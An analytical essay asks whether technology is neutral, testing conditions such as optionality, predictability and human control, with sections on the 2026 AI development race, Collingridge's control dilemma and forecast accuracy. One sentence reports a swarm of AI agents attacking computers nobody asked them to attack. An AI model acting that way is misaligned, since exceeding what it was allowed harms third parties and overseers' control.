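A town council that accepted this argument for electric scooters would fine people for riding on the pavement and would not interfere with the scooters themselves.

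The software engineer Winston Ewert defends something like step 1 in Mind Matters' *Is Technology Neutral?*, where he writes that technology "merely provides options" and forces nobody to take them. But declining a technology protects people only from the effects of their own use, so a resident who never rides a scooter can still trip over one.

Van de Poel raises a similar problem for informed consent, which an engineering ethics textbook had proposed as the test for new technologies. The risk of a nuclear meltdown is collective, so requiring consent from everyone affected would give each person a veto, however large the benefits to everyone else. Van de Poel therefore asks for approval by democratically legitimate bodies and a right to withdraw. For collective risks, step 1 has to mean that a society, not just each of its members, can decline the technology.

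Step 2 is there because an uninformed choice gives little reassurance. A scholar interviewed in Mother Jones' *Technological Innovation Doesn’t Have to Make Us Less Human* makes this point by distinguishing acceptance based on ignorance or deceit from acceptance based on vigorous democratic debate. But people can't get all the information they need from their own use, because one person's experience reveals little about what happens when millions of people do the same thing. *Technology amplifies what you choose to point it at* (2026) advises people worried about AI to ground their concerns in actual experience, and says that the question is what they choose to amplify. That is reasonable advice about one's own habits, but it helps little in judging effects at that scale.

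The first three steps don't ensure that people will choose well without a rule. Morrow's fishermen had a choice, knew the consequences and had boats that did what they wanted, and they still ruined the fishing ground. A quota might have saved it, so the example doesn't refute the policy of governing use.

Step 4 is more plausible for mistakes than for malice, because someone who has made a mistake usually wants to help put it right and an arsonist doesn't. Course notes on the philosopher Dan Lyons, who defended the Luddites in a 1979 article, attribute to him the view that harmful misuse of technical power is likely because know-how runs ahead of "know-whether". If he is right, the risk is manageable only if there is a limit on how much harm one malicious user can do.

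The most serious gap is between steps 5 and 6. Net gain compares having the technology with not having it, but the council has other options. Fast scooters might be better than no scooters, and scooters with a speed limiter might be better still. A limiter also works on every street, whereas police can't be everywhere. So even if all five conditions hold, the conclusion needs a further premise, that governing use works better than changing the design. This premise is plausible for a bread knife, because nobody knows how to make one that cuts bread and can't cut people, but much less plausible for a scooter.

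If a technology fails one of the conditions, the case for leaving it alone is weaker, but a ban may not be the right response. For example, if buyers can't tell what a product does, a label may be enough.

### Choices that come before use

Critics of the phrase "it's just how you use it" often say that the important choices come earlier, in design and production. By the time someone owns a product, its makers have decided much of what it can do, and it may be too late for precautions. Even the maker of a kitchen knife has to think about how to keep a wet hand from sliding onto the blade. The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares AI development to planning a mission to another planet without asking how the crew will survive there. The crew could not make up for that omission by being careful after they landed.

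Producing AI also causes some harms. *Whole-Person Education for AI Engineers* (2025) cites work by Crawford and Joler that traces AI's harms to the environment and workers, including data centres' heavy energy use and exploitative mining for hardware materials. A user with good intentions can't avoid those harms by asking a chatbot better questions.

One reply is that with ordinary tools, only the user varies. On this view, the familiar phrase was a good approximation for knives and guns but fails for AI agents because they make their own choices. *All Technology is Value-neutral* makes a similar exception, conceding that sufficiently advanced AI systems might hold values and that its argument would then need to be reconsidered.

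This reply understates how much design matters in ordinary tools, since a folding knife without a lock can close on a careful person's fingers. But it is right that knives and AI agents differ. A knife maker can test the very thing the customer will hold, while the developer of an AI agent also has to worry about what the agent will choose in situations nobody tested. This is a problem for step 3, which hardly anyone would question for a knife.

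People can accept the point about design without attributing agency to objects. Roots of Progress' *a healthy relationship with technology* argues that people choose and technology doesn't, but also that companies have a duty to make healthier products, such as phones with built-in limits on screen time. It allows some role for law but calls it a blunt instrument. This position is consistent, but it calls for changes to the technology itself. Feenberg goes further and describes a "meta-choice" that comes before individual use, such as a legislature's decision whether to allow guns.

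### How the conditions depend on one another

A technology that does badly on one condition can sometimes make up for it on another. For example, prediction matters less when mistakes are easy to correct. Suppose a new heater model has a one in ten chance of a hidden fault that would cost every buyer $50. If the maker sells a hundred heaters, watches them for a year and can then recall them, the expected loss is $500 (0.1 × 100 × $50). If the maker sells a million before anyone could notice a fault, the expected loss is $5 million, even though the maker's forecast is no more uncertain.

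*Editors' Overview*, which introduces a collection on technology as social experiment, reports Schiaffonati's related distinction between a priori and a posteriori control. A priori control relies on anticipating what an artifact will do, while a posteriori control gives up on full anticipation and takes place after the artifact has entered society. Van de Poel favours gradual introduction for this reason, and draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that trying to anticipate every risk often makes people less able to cope with surprises.

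This strategy has limits. If the heater's fault takes thirty years to appear, a one-year trial won't reveal it. People also have to be able to act on what they learn. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, on biofuels, notes that the idea of an experiment suggests that someone can stop or adjust the technology, or that people can withdraw. David Collingridge's control dilemma explains why this is difficult. While a technology is still easy to change, people don't know its social effects, and by the time they do, it may be too entrenched to change easily.

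Net gain depends on predictability, because nobody can weigh effects they haven't foreseen. That is why van de Poel requires only a reasonable expectation of social benefits, rather than a favourable balance of benefits and risks. Optionality also makes net gain easier to judge. People's continued use of a product is fairly good evidence that it benefits them if they can easily give it up and it harms nobody else, but much weaker evidence if they can't give it up.

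Human control is the hardest condition to replace. If people can no longer stop or correct a system, they may also be unable to decline it later, contain its harms or act on a better forecast. A poor forecast does much less damage to the other conditions as long as people can still stop or correct the system.

All five conditions are matters of degree, and they can hold for one person, society or period and not for another. A retired person may be able to give up a smartphone that a courier needs for work. DDT was easier to give up in rich countries than in India. How far the conditions hold can even differ between effects of the same technology. Van de Poel points out that people have learned a great deal about running reactors from fifty years of nuclear power, but very little about storing waste safely for up to 10,000 years.

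### Whether technology is one class

If the conditions vary this much, a general verdict on "technology" may be of little use in judging a new technology. Elmore (2023) argues in *The "technology" bucket error* that it is almost no use. A bucket error, a term from Anna Salamon, treats separate things as if they were one. Salamon's example is a girl who refuses to admit a spelling mistake because she thinks writers must be able to spell. Elmore says people make the same error when they infer that AI will turn out well because technology has turned out well. The class includes ploughs, hair clips, glucose monitors and computer viruses, which have little in common beyond applied knowledge. She adds that enthusiasts tend not to count nuclear and chemical weapons.

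Elmore accepts that technological progress as a whole has done more good than harm. She disputes only that this is good evidence about the next technology, especially one that could equally well be classed with weapons or "alien minds".

In the comments, Matthew Barnett mostly agreed but defended the rule of thumb that technological progress is good, as long as strong enough evidence can override it. He likewise presumes that lying is wrong, although he knows of exceptions. He also suspects that many people are too pessimistic about whatever is new. Another commenter, jackva, thought the error was ideological and cultural, and noted that support for every technology except AI doesn't fit the usual political camps.

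Extra cases improve a forecast only if they resemble the new one in the ways that matter. An insurer, for example, wouldn't price a motorcycle policy by averaging over everything with wheels. This weakens another argument for the broad class of "all technology", the statistical one that forecasters should use as many past cases as possible because nobody can yet study a finished example of human-level AI.

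The five conditions suggest which resemblances between AI and past technologies matter. To the extent that past technologies turned out well because people could drop the bad ones and repair the rest, their record is a poor guide to a technology that people can't drop or repair. Julian Hazell made a related point in reply to Barnett. Someone might give AI a 90% chance of an abundant future and a 10% chance of catastrophe, and still think the risk far too high because the stakes are large and changing course would be hard. If the good future is worth 100 units and the catastrophe is worth −2,000, the expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 2,000 = −110, even though the good outcome is nine times as likely. Barnett agreed that the risk was far too high and wanted careful regulation. He objected only to calling AI an exception to the rule that technology is good. He and Elmore therefore disagree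 less about what to do than about how to classify AI.

A more serious difficulty with judging technologies one at a time is that people may not be able to separate them. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in 1955 that technologies and the sciences beneath them are closely intertwined. He thought that inhibiting the obnoxious ones in the long run would take "nothing less than a total elimination of all technological progress". If he was right, a society has optionality over technology as a whole or not at all. Elmore's examples of restricted weapons count against the strongest form of von Neumann's claim, since governments have restricted chemical weapons without giving up chemistry. But a state that renounces these weapons still has chemists who know how to make them.

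## Optionality: whether people can decline a technology

The option to decline a technology can belong to a person who might use it, a society that might adopt it, or a developer that might build it. Having one of these options doesn't guarantee the others. A woman who never opens a chatbot can't stop her bank from using one to answer her letters, and a country that bans chatbots can't stop a company abroad from building a better one.

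Almost anyone can decline almost any technology if they accept the consequences, so optionality requires that those consequences be bearable. Someone who refuses to buy a dishwasher has to wash up by hand, as her grandmother did. She misses a benefit, but the dishwasher hasn't made her worse off. Someone who refuses to buy a car in a suburb without buses may well be worse off than her grandmother, who could walk to the shops. Optionality is most at risk when other people's adoption of a technology makes living without it harder than it was before the technology existed.

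### How a new option can remove an old one

Many people, including Winston Ewert, think that technology only adds options. On this view, a commuter who could walk or take the tram before the car can now also drive. If she dislikes driving, she can do what she did before, so the car can't have made her choices worse.

Commuters can freely decline to buy a car only if walking and the tram stay as good as they were. Suppose a tram line costs $1,000 a day to run and 500 passengers pay $2 each. If 100 of them buy cars, the other 400 have to pay $2.50 each to keep the line open. If the higher fare drives away another 80, the remaining 320 have to pay about $3.13 each, although none of them decided anything about cars. Walking gets worse too, because once most customers drive, shopkeepers can move to cheap land at the edge of town and builders can put houses where no tram goes, so a commuter may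 eventually need a car to buy bread.

She then faces lock-in, which means that a technology has become too hard to leave because others have adopted it or built around it. Where the only obstacle is that other people use the technology, an agreement to stop could be enough. An agreement would not undo what has been built, so if everyone in the city agreed tonight to give up driving, the shops would still be five miles away.

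A society can have a choice that its members lack individually. A defender of the car could fairly blame the city council, which could have subsidised the tram and kept shops near houses. But the commuter can't subsidise a tram line by herself, so telling her that nobody is forcing her to drive doesn't help her.

Lock-in isn't always bad. People in a modern city can't easily decline the sewers, and few of them would want to.

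### A platform that everyone would rather leave

A simple model shows how people can get stuck with a technology even when no roads or buildings have been built around it. Suppose using a social platform makes each person worse off by 4 units, for example through wasted time and irritation. Staying off it makes a person worse off by 12 units times the share of other people who use it, because those who stay off miss invitations and conversations.

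| | Cost of using the platform | Cost of staying off |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone else is on it | 4 | 12 |
| Half of the others are on it | 4 | 6 |
| A third of the others are on it | 4 | 4 |
| Nobody else is on it | 4 | 0 |

Using the platform gives each person a payoff of −4, however many others use it. The payoff from staying off falls in proportion to the share of people using it, from 0 if nobody does to −12 if everyone else does. The two choices are equal when one third of people use the platform, since 12 × 1/3 = 4. People join when the share is above one third and leave when it is below. Universal use and no use are therefore both stable, but everyone is better off by 4 when nobody uses the platform.

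In this model, if half the users quit, they would each lose 6 by staying off, so they would return. If 70% quit together, each would lose only 3.6 by staying off, and the rest would follow them. The model also suggests how people could end up on such a platform. They may have lost nothing by using it when they joined, before it filled up with advertisements. Its owner could raise the loss from using it to nearly 12 before anyone had a reason to leave on their own.

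Real people differ, and they care more about their friends than about the average user. A school class of thirty could therefore leave together while everyone else stayed. This makes leaving easier than in the model for small, close groups, but harder for someone whose friends belong to many different circles.

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) tested for a trap of this kind on TikTok and Instagram, using experiments that gave college students a material reason to answer truthfully. Economists usually measure a product's value to its users by treating everyone else's use as fixed, which for a platform means asking what a person would lose by being the only one to leave. By this measure, the students benefited from both platforms. When the researchers also counted the harm that a platform does to people who stay off it, the result turned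 negative, and active users preferred the platform not to exist.

Both results can be true of the same person. In the invented example above, a user would want at least 8 to leave the platform while everyone else stayed (12 − 4), but she would pay up to 4 for everybody to leave. Her continued use is good evidence that she would rather not quit alone, but no evidence that she is glad the platform exists.

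College students may be an extreme case because their social lives depend heavily on what other students use. The finding may not hold for a retired couple who watch cooking videos. But the mechanism isn't limited to platforms. In their 2023 working paper, Bursztyn and colleagues also mention luxury brands, because not owning one can mark a person as low in status.

### Declining AI at work

Employees may find it harder than consumers to decline a technology, because an employer can tell them to use it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that had set a public target of doubling output with AI. The study measured output in pull requests, which are sets of code changes that programmers submit for colleagues to check.

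The developers reached the target, but only after about nine months of using the tools. The change tied to the date of the mandate was only about 9%, and the main gain began when each developer started using AI. He and colleagues checked whether people were splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

These figures suggest that the developers had some choice about when to start using the tools. They don't show that anyone could refuse for good. A programmer who kept writing by hand would have had her output compared with that of colleagues who had doubled theirs, and she would have had to review their longer, AI-written pull requests. Off-hours activity rose from 7% to 11% over the period, and developers were active about one more day a month. Some may have worked in the evening because they liked the new tools and others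 because they were trying to keep up, but activity records can't distinguish between the two.

Most American firms still don't use AI. On one Census Bureau question, the share that use it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. So a firm can usually decline, at least for now, and most firms aren't locked into AI the way most suburbs are locked into cars. These figures don't show whether employees can decline AI at the firms that have adopted it.

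Governments can also refuse an AI system after a developer has built it. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls forced Anthropic, the maker of Claude, to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. These restrictions were brief and applied only to particular models.

### The race between developers

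A developer who declines to build a system has to expect that a rival may build it anyway. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the position of the leading AI companies in these terms. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would do better if they cooperated. Suppose companies A and B can each slow down or race, with these invented payoffs (A's comes first):

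| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B slows down, company A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. So A should race in either case, and so should B. Each company then gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had slowed down.

This problem is harder to solve than the platform's, where the others wanted to leave once enough people had left. Here A gains by racing even after B has slowed down, so a promise from B isn't enough, but a penalty would be. If the government imposed a fine of 2 on any company that raced, racing would yield 2 against a slow rival and −1 against a fast one, and slowing down would be better in both cases. A company could therefore race today while sincerely asking for a law against racing.

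The payoffs might also be wrong, because a company may gain little from winning the race with a system it can't control. If racing against a slower rival were worth 2 instead of 4, each company would prefer to slow down as long as it trusted the other to do the same. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a similar two-player race. Depending on the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and doubt about whether there is a prize at all, both players pause, both race, both want to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the other races to catch up.

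Whether AI companies are in a true prisoner's dilemma thus depends partly on how dangerous they think winning would be, and partly on what governments think. The columnist quotes President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins", and points out that such a belief assumes the largest possible advantage for the winner, which leaves the least room for an agreement.

### What the developers did in 2026

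In February 2026, Anthropic behaved much as the table predicts. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, they included Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argue that no company or country can slow things down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, which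 is roughly what people would ask for if they understood they were in a prisoner's dilemma. The blogger thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories asked to prepare for a slowdown and did not yet ask for one.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called for slower progress now, because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. Under Amodei's three-step plan, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult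 and would need government support.

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed him, but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the whole plan, and that Musk replied in three words. Trump rejected a slowdown and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

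OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. The company later said that the pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The restraint was temporary. OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by Thanksgiving, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

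Anthropic announced a delay of its own on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says the company has taken several steps voluntarily, and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his account of the main one: Anthropic postponed pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

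Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. The loss is probably smaller than six weeks, since UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued and would make up for part of the delay.

If the payoffs in the table were right and nothing else mattered, neither company would have slowed down on its own. So either the companies care about something besides winning, or slowing down hurt them less than the table assumes. Amodei's "Race to the Top" is an explanation of the second kind. He argues that responsible practices attract good employees, and that rivals copy those practices once they notice they are losing candidates.

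*Same Song, New Ticker*, from Tech Trenches, is more cynical. Anthropic had joined the stock market eleven days before the announcement, it released new products throughout the autumn, and its shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement. The article admits that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the announcement may not explain the rise. It also objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when training starts. But it accepts that the company did postpone something, because the delay appears in the prospectus Anthropic filed in October, where a false statement carries legal risk.

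ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found Anthropic developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had already begun this assessment when Amodei published his September essay, so the finding mostly describes Anthropic's pace before the essay and can't show whether the company has slowed down since.

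Developers can also build a model and not release it. Parekh (2026), relaying Axios's reporting in *AI*, writes that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that their most capable internal models are safe to release, and that some of the debate is about whether to train new ones at all. Withholding a model protects the public from misuse of it, but doesn't slow the race if the company uses that model to build the next one. For this reason, another of Anthropic's experiments is a 14-day wait between training a frontier model and using it in research on making future models more capable. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. Concern about rivals would explain why Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than a quarter of that minimum.

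On the same day, OpenAI proposed limits on how much smarter than people an AI system may become. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI argued shared standards would keep cautious companies from losing out to others. OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

The events of 2026 show that a leading developer can decline to train or release a particular model for some weeks. No leading developer has tried to decline permanently. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but only "infeasible" concerns optionality. Because he also doesn't want to stop, his saying that it can't be done is weak evidence about whether it can. thezvi makes a similar complaint in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would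 be desirable if every relevant party joined it. If his answer is no, the behaviour of rivals isn't what keeps Anthropic building.

### Whether powerful AI is inevitable

Countries and companies can decline some technologies. Rich countries gave up DDT, and most governments have renounced chemical weapons. Airlines retired Concorde, the supersonic passenger jet, in 2003, although people still knew how to build it. Some people conclude from the AI race that nobody can decline AI, because if one company or country doesn't build it, another will. These examples show that this reasoning is not true of technology in general.

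The nuclear treaties are closer to the case of AI because they restrained rivals who distrusted each other. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, The New Indian Express recounts, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground, where other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. Amodei models his proposed speed limit on self-improving AI on the SALT agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. The columnist objects that SALT capped missiles, which satellites can count, whereas a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

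This is probably the most important difference between AI and the weapons that governments have managed to restrain. Embedded evaluators try to get around it by working inside the AI companies. They have had only partial success so far, since thezvi reports that the companies are not giving them as much access as employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. It is also hard to imagine China admitting American evaluators on similar terms, or the reverse.

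The other cases resemble AI less. DDT had substitutes, but nothing else does what a powerful AI system is supposed to do. Concorde struggled to make money, while Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public, according to UA.News. A country loses few benefits by giving up chemical weapons, whereas Amodei expects the same AI systems that could be dangerous to help cure diseases.

AI is easier to restrain in some ways. Alberto thinks two American companies dominate the frontier, so an agreement would need few signatures at first. But Amodei puts the American lead over China at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. thezvi thinks the lead is larger and that fear of China is not such a strong objection to a pause. If Amodei is right, American companies could stop on their own for perhaps a year before someone else built what they had declined to build.

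Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent the time on alignment. Someone can believe that powerful AI will arrive eventually and still think that people have a real choice about when, much as the test ban moved nuclear testing underground without ending it.

Believing that a technology is inevitable can also help make it so. This belief makes no difference in the strict prisoner's dilemma, because each company races whatever it expects the other to do. But suppose the danger reduces the value of racing against a slower rival from 4 to 2, and company A thinks B will slow down with probability *p*. Slowing down is then worth 3*p* to A, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so slowing down is better if *p* is more than one half. Two companies with these payoffs would both slow down if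 each thought the other probably would, but hearing repeatedly that nobody can stop could lower that expectation enough to make both race.

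## Predictability: whether the effects can be foreseen

Predictability requires people to foresee only the important effects, and only well enough to make a choice. For example, an insurer can set a premium if it knows roughly how many houses will burn down this year, even if it can't tell which ones.

There are three things to predict: what the device does, how people will use it, and how society changes as a result. For example, the developers of a navigation app that steers drivers around traffic jams can test in an afternoon whether it finds the quicker route. It is harder to predict whether drivers will trust the app enough to leave the main road for an unfamiliar street. The effect on the town is even harder to predict, and the developers' test can't reveal it. If enough drivers follow the app, the quiet street fills up, the residents demand speed bumps, and the route stops being quicker.

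Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions made by Americans in that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about technological change itself. General technical expertise had at best a weak relation to accuracy, and expertise in the specific subject had none.

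### Why people miss the consequences

In a 1936 essay, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, the sociologist Robert K. Merton listed five reasons why actions have results that nobody expected:

- Ignorance. People have to act before they know everything relevant, often because finding out would take too long.
- Error. A common one is to assume that whatever worked last time will work again.
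- What Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Someone wants the immediate result so badly that he doesn't consider the others.
- Basic values. People may feel bound to act in a certain way whatever follows. Merton's example, which he took from Max Weber, is the Protestants whose hard work and thrift made them rich, after which their wealth undermined their thrift.
- Predictions that defeat themselves. Marx predicted that workers would grow poorer, and Merton thought this helped to persuade them to organise, which slowed the process down.

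More research helps with ignorance and some errors, but much less when a company would rather not know. A small field of experts can also persist in a mistake. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* mentions the "Kehoe problem", named after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s. His findings came to determine an official threshold for safe exposure that was wrong.

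Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. Genus and Stirling describe a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners expect demand to grow, so they build extra capacity to avoid a shortage. Consumers respond by using more, and the forecast comes true. The planners seem to have understood demand, though they partly created it, and nobody learns whether people would have been content with less.

The "designer fallacy" is a more specific mistake about use. The term comes from the philosopher Don Ihde, whose *The Designer Fallacy and Technological Imagination* (2008) applies it to the belief that a maker's intention fixes what a technology is for. Thomas Edison's phonograph is a counterexample. In 1878 Edison published a list of uses for it, with dictating letters at the top and music further down. He knew that his machine could record and replay sound, but he was wrong about which use would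 matter most to other people.

People who call technology "only a tool" argue that users, not designers, decide what it is for. If they are right, the designer's plans tell us little about the effects, which makes the predictability condition harder to meet. The effects of a kitchen knife are still predictable because people have used knives for thousands of years and the range of uses is familiar. A new general-purpose technology can also be used in many ways, but it has no long record of use from which to predict its effects.

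### The Collingridge dilemma

Collingridge, whose control dilemma came up earlier, began from two requirements. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them, and they must be able to change the technology. His worry was that people rarely have both at once. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, sets out the reasoning as a formal argument, roughly as follows:

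1. People can try to control a technology early, by predicting its consequences, or late, by reacting to them.
2. If they try early, they fail because their predictions are unreliable.
3. If they try late, they fail because the technology has become rigid.
4. So they fail either way.

Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have anticipated the air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. Seventy years later everyone could see the problems, but other technologies had come to depend on the car, so changing it meant changing them too. There are also non-technical obstacles. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, lists administrative capacity, legal authority and political support, along with technical competence, among the requirements for controlling a risk effectively.

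Step 3 is too strong. Collingridge wrote that late control is "costly and slow", not impossible. Governments did take lead out of petrol, but only decades after manufacturers had put it in. The dilemma is better understood as a claim about delay and expense, and how much these matter depends on what happens in the meantime.

Step 2 also doesn't hold in every case. Croy points out that a technology can be new without being completely unfamiliar. Anyone assessing the electric car in 1990 could draw on most of a century's experience with cars. He thinks that for many technologies, perhaps most, people know something about the effects before it is too late.

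### Whether correction can replace prediction

Collingridge saw no hope in better forecasting. He recommended favoring decisions that people can easily correct, which he called corrigible. A decision is highly corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can undo that damage quickly and cheaply.

Genus and Stirling explain that in practice this means choosing many small units over a few huge ones and keeping fixed costs low, so that there is less to write off. Long lead times, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure are warning signs. Collingridge found these features in nuclear power, the American space shuttle, large irrigation schemes and prefabricated tower blocks. He admitted that flexibility is usually expensive.

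Suppose a country expects to need ten units of new electricity supply. It can build one large power station for $1,000 million, or up to ten small ones for $120 million each, adding them as demand grows. If the country does need all ten, the small stations cost $1,200 million, so the large one saves $200 million. If demand stops growing after four, the small stations cost only $480 million, and the large one has wasted $520 million. (These figures are invented, and they leave out running costs.)

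If *p* is the probability that the country will need all ten units, the small stations cost 480 + 720*p* million dollars on average, which is less than 1,000 as long as *p* is below about 72%. So the planners should pay for flexibility unless they are fairly sure that the country will need all ten. But they still need some forecast, because they can't tell whether the flexibility is worth its price without estimating *p*.

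Croy's main objection is that if nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it or of discovering it late. A developer can't spend the whole budget on detecting errors and has to decide how much is enough. The errors might turn out to be rare or trivial. When a problem is urgent, as with the search for an AIDS treatment, a faster and less flexible approach may be the reasonable choice.

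Collingridge answered that people can judge how flexible a system is by looking at the system itself, without knowing how it will interact with the world. The small power stations, for example, are obviously easier to stop building than the large one. Croy replies that this shows only that the small stations are flexible, not that flexibility is worth paying for. That seems right, but it weakens Collingridge's argument less than Croy suggests. Genus and Stirling note that experience with a class of similar decisions may be enough to avoid big mistakes, even when people know little about the particular technology. A planner who knows that past demand forecasts were often badly wrong has a reason to put *p* below 72%, whether or not she can predict demand herself.

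A forecast therefore has to meet a lower standard when the decision is corrigible. In the example, the planners need only know whether they are above or below 72%. People can't correct a mistake they don't notice, so somebody also needs at least a rough idea of what might go wrong. It also matters whether they can undo the harm once they find it. Croy's advice is more modest than Collingridge's. Croy says that when people know very little, they should develop several alternatives and make sure that some of them are easy to correct.

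### Whether designers can plan for side effects

The Consilience Project, which publishes essays on technology and social problems, is more hopeful about the third kind of prediction. It argues that new technologies inevitably change people's habits, values and relationships, and that designers should consider these second-order effects as part of their job. To help them, it offers some general propositions, including that technologies develop together in sets, shift power towards those who adopt them first, and change what people pay attention to.

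The Consilience Project's simplest example is the bathroom scale. The scale does what its makers intended, which is to weigh people accurately at home, but it also shows them a number every morning. According to the essay, people came to overvalue that number, although measures such as blood pressure and cardiovascular capacity are better guides to health. The essay also reports a correlation between the availability of scales and rising cases of anorexia. This correlation is limited evidence that scales contributed to the rise, because fashion, advertising and many other things changed as scales became common, and a growing concern with weight would itself have led people to buy scales.

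The general rule that people care more about what they can measure is plausible, and somebody could have used it to predict the overvaluing before the first scale went on sale. But the same rule suggests that people with a household thermometer would overvalue the temperature of their homes, and hardly anybody does. It is easy to choose the scale as an example of the rule working now that we know what happened.

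The essay asks designers to plan for second-order effects, yet repeatedly describes them as unpredictable. It traces a chain from the plough to food surpluses and fortified towns, and from draught animals to the belief that humans should rule nature, which it says helped prepare the way for the industrial revolution. It also says that the people who first built and used ploughs could not have predicted any of this. Even if each link were likely, the whole chain wouldn't be, because six steps that each have an 80% chance of following from the one before have only about a 26% chance of all happening (0.8⁶).

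Some side effects are easier to foresee. The Consilience Project observes that satellite navigation weakens people's sense of direction. People tend to lose skills they stop practising, so a designer could have predicted this. Designers can probably plan for effects like this one, which follow directly from using the product, but it would be unreasonable to expect the inventor of the plough to plan for the industrial revolution.

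### The record of technology forecasts

The best protection against hindsight is to check forecasts that people wrote down beforehand. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, did this for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. Her team extracted 769 forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents, mostly from the 1960s to the 1990s, and established what had happened for 435 of them. A forecast without its own range of dates counted as a success if the event came early or late by no more than 30% of the forecast period. For example, an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003.

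About a third of the forecasts succeeded. For technology the figure was 47 out of 128, or 37%, which was better than for the economy and slightly worse than for population. The methods differed more:

| How the forecasters worked | Successes | Forecasts checked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending trends in numerical data | 38 | 80 | 48% |
| Extending trends described in words | 15 | 37 | 41% |
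| Models | 41 | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 40 | 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 10 | 61 | 16% |

(The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.)

The low score for experts should be treated with some caution because nearly all of their forecasts came from a single 1964 report, whose questions may have been harder. Still, every method did better than uninformed guessing, and overall the forecasts were as likely to place an event too early as too late.

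Forecasts of more than twenty years did no worse than forecasts of ten. One reason may be that the scoring allowed a ten-year forecast to miss by only three years but a thirty-year forecast to miss by nine. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study that Mullins worked on, did find a difference. Of the nine forecast attributes it tested, only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy.

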